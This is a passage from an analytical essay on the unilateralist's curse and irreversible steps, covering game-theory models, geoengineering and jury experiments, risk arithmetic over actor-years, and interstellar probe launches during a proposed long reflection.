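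The actors' errors are not independent when they read the same reports or consult the same advisers. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like a single actor and the chance that someone acts would drop to 15.9%, though none of them would object when they were wrong.

### What actors can learn from each other's restraint

The actors in the formula follow their own estimates and learn nothing from one another. If the five pooled their estimates and acted on the average, their chance of taking the harmful step would fall from 58% to about 1%. Even actors who cannot talk to each other may learn something from the fact that nobody else has acted.

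*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works out how perfectly rational altruists would decide whether to act. Imagine fifteen scientists, each able to publish a dangerous paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. One scientist's choice matters only if all the others stay silent. If the others follow their impressions, their silence means that fourteen equally good judges think publication would do harm. The chance that a lone scientist with a favourable impression is right is then less than one in a million, so that scientist should stay silent too.

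But if all the scientists reason like this and stay silent whatever they think, their silence carries no information, and a scientist with a favourable impression has no reason to distrust that impression. In the stable outcome, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time.

Under that rule, somebody publishes a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen scientists follow their impressions. Adding more scientists hardly changes the figure, which levels off at about 42%. So the claim that disaster becomes certain as the group grows is true only if the actors ignore what their position implies. With other assumptions about accuracy and stakes, this limit can be close to 0% or 100%. The caution also means that about 18% of the time nobody publishes a paper that would have done good.

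Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves a more general result for identical actors who cannot communicate. If they all adopt the best rule they could share, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone, so well-meaning actors would have no reason to break it. Where the rule involves chance, however, as with the 15%, a single actor who changes the odds does no harm either, so it has no positive reason to keep to them. If several actors changed their odds at once, the group could lose much of its protection.

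Probably few people reason this way. Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation is usually too difficult for human actors, and participants in Lewis and colleagues' experiments mostly acted too readily. The LessWrong essay is more optimistic, citing a study of federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality. But firms can learn from repeated auctions, whereas people can't practise taking an irreversible step. The simple formula is probably safer for a first estimate.

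### When actors want different things

Some actions have different value for different people. A hot country may want a good deal of artificial cooling and a cold one none, without either being mistaken. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls something of this kind a "gob", because it is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is. If it is also so cheap that cost deters nobody, the actor who wants the most of it, called the free driver, imposes that level on everyone.

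Suppose each country prefers a certain quantity of sulphate in the stratosphere. Any country that wants more than the current total adds it, and nobody can take any out. The total therefore rises to the highest quantity that any country prefers, and every country that wanted less gets more than it wanted. Weitzman notes that this could still be better for the world than no cooling.

This case resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the outcome depends on the strongest preference rather than the most favourable estimate. Better information would not stop the hot country from wanting a cooler planet. There may also be no probability to calculate, because if the actors' wishes are fixed, the outcome depends on whether the group includes someone who wants to take the step.

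Weitzman admits that the model is a drastic simplification. It treats cooling as free because one estimate puts the cost at only about eight billion dollars a year, and it leaves out threats and side payments. Horton puts the cost at tens of billions, plus sanctions, which would make acting alone much more expensive than the model assumes. The model also assumes that others cannot easily reverse the cooling. Weitzman says the outcome would be anarchy if they could reverse it at no cost. He proposes deciding on cooling by supermajority vote.

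### Free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction on undergraduates at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, with six teams to a group, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. In each of 15 rounds a team chose how much to "produce", from 0 to 15 units, and the result depended on the group's total. Two teams did best if the total was 2, two if it was 6 and two if it was 10. A team that produced g units, in a group whose total was G, earned

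150 − 4|g| − 10|G − G*|

tokens, where G* was its ideal total and the vertical bars mean the size of a number regardless of its sign. Each unit cost its producer 4 tokens, and each unit by which the total missed a team's ideal cost that team 10. A team that wanted 10 therefore gained 6 tokens from every unit it added until the total reached 10, whatever this did to the others. The group as a whole would have earned most at a total of 6.

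The average total was 9.8. The teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of it, and they earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted 2. The groups earned 82% of the best possible total payoff, slightly less than the 87% the theory predicts.

The game tests conflicting preferences, not mistaken estimates. Every team knew all the ideals and could work out what each total would pay, so nobody could be wrong about the value of producing more. Only 72 students played this version, in 36 teams split into six groups. Because the teams in a group reacted to one another for 15 rounds, the main statistical tests rest on six independent observations.

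A second experiment makes the result more credible. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, recruited 192 students at the University of Wyoming for five versions of the game. The students played as individuals in groups of three, with ideals of 2, 6 and 10. They could not communicate and met new partners in each of 20 rounds. In the basic version, the average total was 10.01, close to the theory's prediction of 10 and above the optimum, which was again 6.

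The individual choices fitted the theory less well. In theory, the free driver, the player who wanted a total of 10, should have produced all of it, but that player supplied only 64%. The other two supplied the rest, and even the player who wanted a total of 2 contributed a little over one unit on average. The total still reached the level the free driver wanted. As Cherry and colleagues point out, a real country could produce less cooling than it wants and the world might still end up with too much.

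Two other versions reduced the excess slightly. When players had unequal endowments, the average fell to 9.15, apparently because those who wanted less cooling produced less. The average was 9.48 in a version where only the largest single contribution counted, which is closer to a probe launch, where one act is enough. The free driver came closer to the theory's prediction in that version, producing 9.11 units, while the other players together contributed about six units that mostly had no effect.

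The others have so much to lose that they might do better to pay the free driver to stop. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, let teams in the Bologna game offer payments that became binding if the recipient produced the requested amount. In theory the payments could have brought the groups to the optimum, but they raised earnings only modestly. Many offers would have left one side worse off, and recipients passed up some that would have benefited both. Even when the experimenters simplified the bargaining, payments went through 48% of the time between pairs of teams and only 28% in groups of six. Even when a compromise would satisfy an actor with different values, it may be hard to reach.

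### When others can push back

Abatayo and colleagues also ran a version in which teams could produce negative amounts, down to −15, to cancel what others produced. In theory, the teams that want 10 produce as much as they can, the teams that want 2 cancel as much as they can, and the teams in the middle bring the total to 6. The group would reach its best level but earn only 67% of the best possible payoff, because teams waste so much effort offsetting each other.

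The groups did far worse than that and earned 34%. Their total averaged 5.97, almost exactly the optimum of 6, but it varied widely between rounds. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or above in about 16%. Missing the target reduced the groups' earnings twice as much as the tug-of-war did. They probably missed it because many teams avoided extreme choices to prevent escalation, which made the total hard to predict. The variation shrank with experience but never disappeared.

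In the Wyoming experiment, too, players who could counteract one another reached the right level on average, at 6.06 when endowments were equal. They wasted less effort than the theory predicts but coordinated badly, and earned between 25% and 50% of the best possible payoff, compared with a predicted 59% to 68%. In both experiments, groups earned less when players could undo one another's acts than they had under free driving. However, neither game allowed sanctions or military threats, and Abatayo and colleagues accept that the prospect of military intervention might restrain a real free driver.

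Nobody can cancel out the launch of a fast probe, so this kind of contest cannot happen. Launching one therefore fits the case Weitzman describes, in which reversal is impossible and whoever has the most extreme preference decides the outcome.

### Mistakes and motives together

Any real group of capable actors is likely to include some who misjudge the step and some who want it for their own reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each of twenty actors has an independent 5% chance of wanting the step regardless of its effect on everyone else, and otherwise judges it as in the formula. The chance that someone acts then rises from 37% to 77% at V* = −2, and from under 3% to 65% at V* = −3.

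The harm a step would do deters altruists, including most of those who sometimes misjudge, but it does not deter an actor with other aims. So the worse the step, the more likely it is that whoever takes it understands the harm. For the steps that a long reflection most needs to prevent, whether any of the actors able to take them would want the result may matter more than how well those actors judge.

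## Estimating how the danger grows as the step gets cheaper

The basic formula assumes a fixed number of capable actors, each of which decides once. Neither assumption suits a restraint meant to last for generations. As technology improves, the step gets cheaper and more actors can afford it, and each can change its mind in any later year.

The number of actors able to take a step can grow much faster than its price falls. The world has a few thousand billionaires and roughly 60 million people who own at least a million dollars. If the price of a step fell a thousandfold, from a billion dollars to a million, the number of people who could afford it would rise more than ten-thousandfold. Actors also need skill and equipment, but both tend to spread as a technology matures.

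### Multiplying actors by years

Suppose each of N actors has the same chance p of taking the step in any one year, whatever the others do and whatever it decided before. The chance that somebody takes it within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

The danger therefore depends on the number of actor-years, which is the number of capable actors multiplied by the years they have to hold off. When the total chance is small, it is close to N × T × p. Ten actors holding off for a hundred years add up to a thousand actor-years, the same as a thousand actors holding off for one year.

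Someone who wants to keep the total chance of defection at 1% can work backwards to how reliable each actor has to be. These are the highest yearly chances per actor that would do it:

| Capable actors | 10-year restraint | 100-year restraint | Million-year restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
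| 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

If a restraint has to last ten years instead of a hundred, each actor's yearly chance of breaking it can be about ten times as high for the same overall risk. The last column is there because MacAskill once suggested that the long reflection might take perhaps a million years.

These standards are hard to meet. Roughly six people in 100,000 are murdered each year worldwide, although nearly every society forbids and punishes murder. If capable actors broke a restraint at about that rate, the chance that at least one of ten would break it within a century would be 6%, while at least one of ten thousand would probably break it within two years.

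The calculation overstates the danger if actors are consistent, since a government that has refused for nine years will probably refuse in the tenth. But leaders die or lose elections, and their successors judge for themselves. If five actors face a step with a true value of −3 and each decides once, the chance that someone acts is 0.7%. If a successor replaces each of them every ten years, a century involves fifty separate judgments and the chance rises to about 6.5%.

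### When destruction becomes easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that people could have made nuclear weapons from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom thinks that if bombs had been that easy to make, many cities would have been destroyed, because among millions of people a few would have set one off out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it the "apocalyptic residual".

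Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems or stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

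How easy the technology must be before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a germ in a year that would kill billions after one release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. As with the germ, one successful probe launch is enough, but the people who might attempt it include space-settlement enthusiasts, who far outnumber the apocalyptic residual.

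In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members could end it. The median survival time is about 0.7 divided by N × p. To get a rough idea of N, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques. Over eight years it listed more than 1.5 million authors, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He thinks a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilization. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance of using it in a given year, the median survival time would be 700 years, but the chance of disaster would reach 1% within ten years.

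Growth in the number of actors shortens these times. In Sotos's model, a median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable actors grows by 1% a year. He also imagines hospitals in which a million employees routinely write genetic programs for viruses that treat cancer. If the same skills could end civilization, each employee's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1% over ten years, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

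The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Publishing on genetic techniques is a long way from being able to build such a weapon, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms today. He has no data on p. Robin Hanson is sceptical of the trend itself. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with weapons such as bombs, germs or computer hacking. His complaint about the evidence is fair, though a record of past attacks would not reveal a capability that nobody had yet used.

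### The price of a probe

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Automated machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power from each new batch of collectors to mine material for the next. This would take about 31 years, with most of the digging done in the last four. The swarm would then power launchers that fire the probes at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator, and all but the simplest would have a rocket to slow down on arrival. Launching the whole fleet would take at most six hours of the swarm's energy output.

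That figure depends heavily on the weight of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly by analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can still grow into oaks. The more conservative design they cite weighs 500 tons, and nobody yet knows how to build either. With the 500-ton design, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, depending on the type of rocket.

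A lone defector needs only one probe. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, their slowest design, a 35-tonne craft travelling at half the speed of light, would need about as much energy as humanity now uses in ten months, which is more than any government could spare today. Once the swarm existed, an actor with a billionth of its output could launch such a probe roughly every two hours. If ten billion people shared the output equally, any of them could accumulate enough energy in less than a day. To keep the chance of any launch over a century to 1%, each person's chance of launching a probe in a given year could then be no higher than 1 in 100 trillion.

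Slower probes would be much cheaper because they need less energy to launch and less fuel to brake, but faster ones could overtake them. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes a century to reach a star ten light years away. A pursuer travelling at half the speed of light takes twenty years, so it could leave almost eighty years later and still arrive first. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, also expects that later ships could catch the first interstellar missions. The relevant price for a restraint is therefore that of a launch nobody can overtake, which will become affordable later than a slower launch.

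If launching takes an advanced civilization so few resources, it is odd that no other civilization's probes have arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from more than two million galaxies. It is more likely that such civilizations are extremely rare than that they all chose restraint, since a single defector in any of them would have been enough to end its restraint. If they are that rare, we can't infer from the absence of probes how well restraint works.

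### Settled stars as new actors

A successful launch would also create new actors. Spreading out protects a civilization from local disasters, and Sotos models each planet separately because a plague on one need not kill the people on another. But JordanStone lists hypothetical disasters that could cross space. One is vacuum decay, in which space would shift into a more stable state and destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Another is a self-replicating weapon that seeks out inhabited systems. If any settled system could start such a disaster, each new settlement would add another possible defector. JordanStone concludes that, given enough time, the chance that one of them starts such a disaster is effectively 100%.

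Toby Ord makes the same point with numbers in a passage quoted in JordanStone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*. He says that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. For the total risk over a billion years to stay at 1%, each system's yearly risk would have to be below one in ten billion trillion.

The weakest part of the argument is the physics. JordanStone puts the probability that such disasters are possible, and could destroy a galactic civilization, at 20% to 70% "depending on the day". The overall chance of catastrophe cannot exceed that estimate, however many star systems people settle, because repeated attempts cannot cause an impossible disaster. Some of the threats may also be avoidable. For example, a field of debris around a star system might destroy anything approaching at close to the speed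 of light, though it would not stop vacuum decay.

The settled systems might not act independently either. If advanced civilizations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or if the founders send the same AI to every star, 100 billion systems may behave like a much smaller number of actors. JordanStone regards moral convergence as one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. Convergence would not help if they all made the same mistake, and a central authority that restrained them could also fail.

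Near-certainty also requires that the yearly chance does not keep falling. If it fell by 1% every year, the total danger over all future time would be no more than that of a hundred years at the original rate. It is unclear whether anything could bring about such a steady fall among billions of distant societies. JordanStone wants to ban interstellar travel until a system of governance can observe and block every route to such a disaster, and remarks that these requirements more or less describe God. If that is even partly right, a single launch could make every later restraint harder to keep, because it would have to cover all the societies the launch founded.

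### How fast a capability spreads now

Nobody can measure how fast the ability to launch probes would spread, but there are recent figures on the spread of another powerful capability, AI. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and can refuse users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

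Other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public data and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on public questions. *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months.

A company may also release a capability widely soon after restricting it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was unusually good at hacking. About two months later, on June 9, it launched a model of the same class for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything the selected organizations had. The interval reflects one company's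 decision and does not measure how long rivals needed to catch up. Still, two months is very little time to negotiate a restraint while only a few organizations have access.

Suppose only one actor has a capability for four months, and then 10,000 actors have it for the rest of a century. The first period contributes a third of an actor-year and the second nearly a million. Almost all the danger comes after the capability has spread, so the first holder's good conduct is little reassurance.

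Probes would spread more slowly than software, because building a launcher costs far more than copying a file. AI might give thousands of groups the knowledge to design a launcher within months of the first success, but they would still need the energy and machinery. Space hardware is getting cheaper, though. Forethought observes that SpaceX has cut the cost of sending material into space, and that this has revived interest in space governance.

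### Cheaper defence

The same progress can help defenders. Bostrom writes that a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. In Sotos's model, defence reduces N directly, because an actor counts only if its attack would succeed. If vaccines improved fast enough, fewer people could be able to end civilization with a germ even as cheap biotechnology let more people design dangerous ones.

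Sotos doubts that they would. Someone has to detect a new germ, identify it, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them, all before the disease takes hold. A defence against one germ may also be useless against the next. Software defences can also arrive too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

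Any defence against a probe would have to work before the launch, or soon enough afterwards for a pursuer to catch the probe. Strong defences around settled star systems would make them safer from one another's weapons, but would also help a defector hold whatever it reached first.

### A reflection of a few years

AI might also reduce the danger by shortening the wait. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people think. It argues that a few years of AI-assisted reflection, which supporters call a "deep reflection", might achieve more than humans could in a thousand years.

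If the number of capable actors stayed the same, cutting the wait from 1,000 years to five would reduce the actor-years by a factor of 200. But AI good enough to do the thinking would probably also help more actors acquire the capability. Ten actors waiting for 1,000 years accumulate 10,000 actor-years. If AI shortened the wait to five years but raised the number of actors to 10,000, the total would be 50,000 actor-years, five times the original exposure. With 1,000 actors, it would be half the original. AI therefore reduces the exposure only if it speeds up moral inquiry by a larger factor than it increases the number of actors able to pre-empt that inquiry.

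It is also unclear how much of the wait is thinking time. AI can search for arguments quickly, but people may need years to discuss the conclusions and decide whether to accept them. One reader of the essay objected that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long chain becomes unreliable unless people stop to test it against experience. The reader would rather reflect and expand at the same time. That is sensible for experiments that people can abandon, such as a new kind of city or school, but once a fast probe leaves with an untested idea, people can no longer reach it.

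### The danger and cost of waiting

Hanson thinks a long restraint is dangerous in itself. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* argues that irreversible change is common. Many small choices are correlated, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are enormously hard for a society to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional disasters such as nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called "world government". People would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change, and the regime might last forever.

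This is a powerful objection to freezing society, but Ord proposes something narrower. He suspects that the best route to existential security is the minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. A temporary ban on fast probe launches could therefore satisfy both of them, but a ban on every change that would be hard to reverse could not, because it would cover much of ordinary economic and cultural life.

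Even a narrow ban becomes more intrusive as the step gets cheaper. If only ten governments could launch a probe, inspectors could enforce the ban by watching a few large sites. If 100 million people could do it, enforcement might require watching nearly everyone, including defectors beyond the law's reach, unless the capability itself could be removed. Hanson's fear of world government therefore becomes more justified as costs fall, even if no other acts are banned.

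The founders of a restraint could make it expire so that it doesn't become permanent by default. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless they are reauthorized. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But if renewal requires unanimity, one member can end the restraint by refusing to renew it.

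Waiting loses little territory. The expansion of the universe carries roughly one part in five billion of the reachable region out of range each year, so a thousand-year delay would lose about one part in five million, and a million-year delay about 0.02%. A small improvement in how people used the rest would easily make up for that.

The risk of dying while waiting is more serious. If civilization had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying itself each year, a thousand years of reflection would carry a 1% risk, but civilization would almost certainly not survive a million years. This is a good reason for Ord to put existential security first. The right length for the reflection also depends on how safe the world has become by then.

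The delay might also harm the people who live through it. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that the proposal places little value on economic growth, and that a ban on interstellar settlement would presumably limit resources eventually. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's warnings about conflict and suffering in space, argues that there is a real risk people will take such warnings too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing there. Ord expects most progress to continue during the reflection, which would keep these harms small for a long time. But if the resources of one solar system began to limit growth, more people would have a reason to leave, and each actor's yearly chance of defecting would probably rise.

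## Deciding whether to act when you are able to

An actor who can take an irreversible step and honestly expects it to do good must still decide whether that expectation is reason enough to take it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which the actor should lower its chance of acting alone, or of blocking alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. The relevant bias is the one an actor could expect beforehand, so a lucky result does not excuse ignoring the principle.

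An actor can comply by sharing evidence with the others, correcting its own estimate, or leaving the decision to someone else while keeping its opinion. An actor that complies may still end up acting. Armstrong says that before a large technology company releases an innovation, it should take the curse into account rather than rely on its first, naive judgment, though he adds that this doesn't mean it should hold the innovation back. He thinks small companies have less need to worry, because regulators are more likely to be able to remove their products afterwards.

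### Sharing the evidence

It makes sense to talk first with the others who could act. An enthusiastic actor may know something they don't, or may have missed something they all know, and sharing information is the easiest way to find out which.

Sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone make a weapon. The scientists can discuss this among themselves, but they cannot consult every other laboratory that might make the same discovery, because that would disclose it before they had decided whether to. They could still describe the kind of danger in general terms to someone they trust. In other cases the actors don't know who the others are, or there are too many of them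 to consult.

People may also still disagree after sharing evidence. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people must give a claim the same probability if they meet two conditions. First, they share a prior, which is the probability they would give the claim before seeing any evidence. Second, their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The result holds even if they have never shown each other their evidence. If one of them stays optimistic after hearing the other's doubts, that is a sign of strong evidence, which the doubter should take into account.

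A group of such people would be free of the curse because no member's estimate would be higher than the rest, though they might still all be wrong.

The weakest assumption is that everyone starts with the same prior. Suppose two governments see the same report, and that such a report is three times as likely if the step is good as if it is bad. A government that initially thought there was a 50% chance that the step was good should now think the chance is 75%, while one that started at 10% should now think it is 25%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and rereading the report will not resolve their disagreement. On most practical matters, experience gradually brings people's priors closer, but nobody has any experience of settling a galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues add that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge, for the same reasons that it is hard to share the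 evidence.

Aumann's theorem is still useful as a check. If an actor knows what its peers honestly think and still disagrees, it has evidence they lack, it started from different assumptions, or somebody is reasoning badly. It can test the first explanation by showing them the evidence. If they have seen everything and remain unconvinced, the actor has much less reason to think it is right.

### Correcting for one's position

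Actors who cannot talk to each other can still adjust their estimates. Experienced bidders do this at auctions, and economists call it bid shading. A bidder for an oil field asks what the field is probably worth if her bid is the highest, and offers less than her first estimate.

The equivalent for an altruist is to imagine that nobody else takes the step, because the altruist's restraint makes no difference if somebody else takes it anyway. The altruist should then ask what the step is probably worth, given that everyone else considered it and declined.

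Bostrom and colleagues work out how high an estimate would then have to be. They assume that the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1, and that errors of judgment do the same. Each of N actors takes the step only if its estimate exceeds a threshold T, which is the same for all of them. The best threshold is the one that maximizes the average, over all possible values of V*, of

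V* × [1 − F(T − V*)^N]

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one actor's estimate exceeds the threshold. The best threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for each of two actors and 1 for each of four, so each of four actors should ignore any apparent benefit smaller than a typical error of judgment.

With five actors, the best threshold is about 1.13. It cuts the chance that someone takes the harmful step from 58% to 8%, but it also makes the group miss more good steps. The chance that all five pass up a step worth +1 rises from about 0.01% to 5%, and for a step worth +0.5 it rises from 0.3% to about 22%.

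These thresholds assume that half of all possible steps are good. An actor who thinks that steps of a certain kind are worth −1 on average would need an estimate above +1 even if nobody else could act. For a first probe launch, the actor would have to guess this average, the size of its own errors, and the number of others who could have launched. Bostrom and colleagues also note that the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number. It is easier to apply the rough rule that an actor needs stronger evidence the more people could have acted and chose not to.

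### Why "follow your own impression" defeats itself

The earlier example of fifteen scientists with a dangerous paper shows how strong this correction can be. Here, n is the number of scientists and p is the chance that any one scientist's impression is right.

Suppose all n scientists plan to follow their impressions. One of them has a favourable impression and considers the decisive case. If nobody else publishes, the other n − 1 must all have unfavourable impressions. Hers cancels out one of those, which leaves n − 2 against publishing. The chance that publication would be good is therefore

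1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

Suppose each scientist in a group must decide whether to speak, speaking is as likely to be right as staying silent, and each scientist's impression of which is right is 75% accurate. If the others follow their impressions, a scientist who favors speaking changes the outcome only when all of them oppose it. In that case, the chance that speaking is right is 25% with three scientists and 10% with four, so even in a small group she should stay silent. Everyone following their impressions is therefore not an equilibrium, which in game theory is a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by departing alone. At 75% accuracy, universal silence isn't an equilibrium either, because she would learn nothing about her colleagues' impressions from their silence, and her own would give her reason to speak.

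Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found a similar problem in *Convicting the Innocent*, which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any juror can block a conviction alone, so a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may infer that the others know better, and vote guilty too. In their model, the unanimity rule can lead juries to convict many innocent people and acquit many guilty ones, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

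The scientists' way out is to publish only some of the time when their impression is favourable. They choose a probability at which the decisive case is evenly balanced, so that neither publishing nor staying silent looks better. Let q be the lowest chance of a good result at which they would want the paper published. If harm and benefit would be equally large, q is 0.5, and if the harm would be nine times as large, q is 0.9. A scientist with a favourable impression then publishes with probability

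p_g = (r − 1) / (pr − (1 − p)), where r = [(1 − q)p / (q(1 − p))]^(1 / (n − 1))

With fifteen scientists, 75% accuracy and q = 0.5, r is about 1.08, which gives the earlier figure of 15%. Under this rule, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper is 43%. A majority vote would cut it to about 2%, so finding out what the others think works much better than reasoning carefully alone.

By the formula, scientists should publish less often when the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit. At q = 0.7, a scientist with a favourable impression should publish about 3.5% of the time. Somebody would then publish a harmful paper 12% of the time, and a good paper would go unpublished 67% of the time. At q = 0.9, the formula gives a negative number, so nobody should ever publish. An impression that is right 75% of the time is too weak to justify the risk, even for a scientist with no colleagues.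 The same may be true of many steps that a long reflection would postpone. If a mistake would be far worse than a delay, an altruist with only moderately good evidence should wait, even if nobody else could act.

The scientists have to randomize only because their impressions come in two kinds. An actor who can tell strong impressions from weak ones can instead act only on the strongest, which is how Bostrom and colleagues' threshold works.

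### Do people reason this way?

A jury experiment offers some evidence that they do. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave each member of three- and six-person juries private information about whether the defendant was guilty. Some juries decided by majority and others had to be unanimous to convict, and some could take a preliminary vote. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict although their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts.

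The theory predicted verdicts less well. It implied that unanimous juries would convict more innocent defendants than majority juries, but in the experiment they convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results by assuming that jurors reason strategically but make mistakes.

Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror might also vote guilty against her own information simply because she doesn't want to be the one who decides. Lewis and colleagues found a similar dislike of sole responsibility in their experiments on risky events. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, point out that the jury results could be explained by either this motive or reasoning about the decisive case, and they designed an experiment that could distinguish the two.

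In their game, a computer draws a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. Two computer players see its colour and vote. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a probability that the human player knows, and otherwise votes red. The human votes without seeing the ball, and wins $2 if the majority vote matches its colour. If the ball is red, the two computer players already form a majority, so the human's vote can matter only if the ball is blue. The human should therefore always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red.

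In Esponda and Vespa's voting experiment, 79% of the players who received no feedback were still voting wrongly after many rounds, as were 50% of those who received detailed feedback. Hints about when their vote would matter made little difference. But when a new group could see how the computers in the game had voted before making their own choice, only 22% got it wrong. When the successful players in that group then played the original version, with the computers' votes hidden, 79% of them failed.

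People are fairly good at learning from what others have done, but bad at learning from what others would have done in a hypothetical case. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) found the same weakness in a different experiment. People departed further from correct updating when they had to reason about evidence they had not yet seen. Explaining the curse to someone who could launch a probe may therefore achieve less than giving them a list of the people who could have launched one and decided not to.

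### Deferring in action but not in opinion

An actor can also keep its estimate and let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this moral deference and summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". It suits people who cannot do the calculations, or who have done them and still disagree.

Bostrom and colleagues' simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person able to take the step may decide whether to take it. The rule removes the curse, even though height has nothing to do with good judgment, because one person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That person can still make mistakes, however, and Bostrom and colleagues think people would be very unlikely to accept the rule.

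It is easier to ask people to defer to laws and customs because they already accept them. In 2003, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish those papers. They did this after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The agreement had no legal force, but an editor who followed it was no longer relying only on personal judgment. This kind of deference works only as well as the institution, which may be biased, and many international decisions have no relevant law.

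When there is no institution and no way to communicate, an actor can imagine a vote and act only if it thinks most of those able to act would vote in favour. This works well if the actor predicts the others' views correctly. But people tend to assume that others agree with them, and an enthusiast who assumes this will imagine winning the vote. If all five actors expect the others to share their view, they act exactly as they would without the rule. Bostrom and colleagues expect the imagined vote to help somewhat even when the predictions are poor, provided the most optimistic actors know that they are optimists. An actor that wants to use the rule honestly might write down its prediction and then ask one or two of the others how they would vote.

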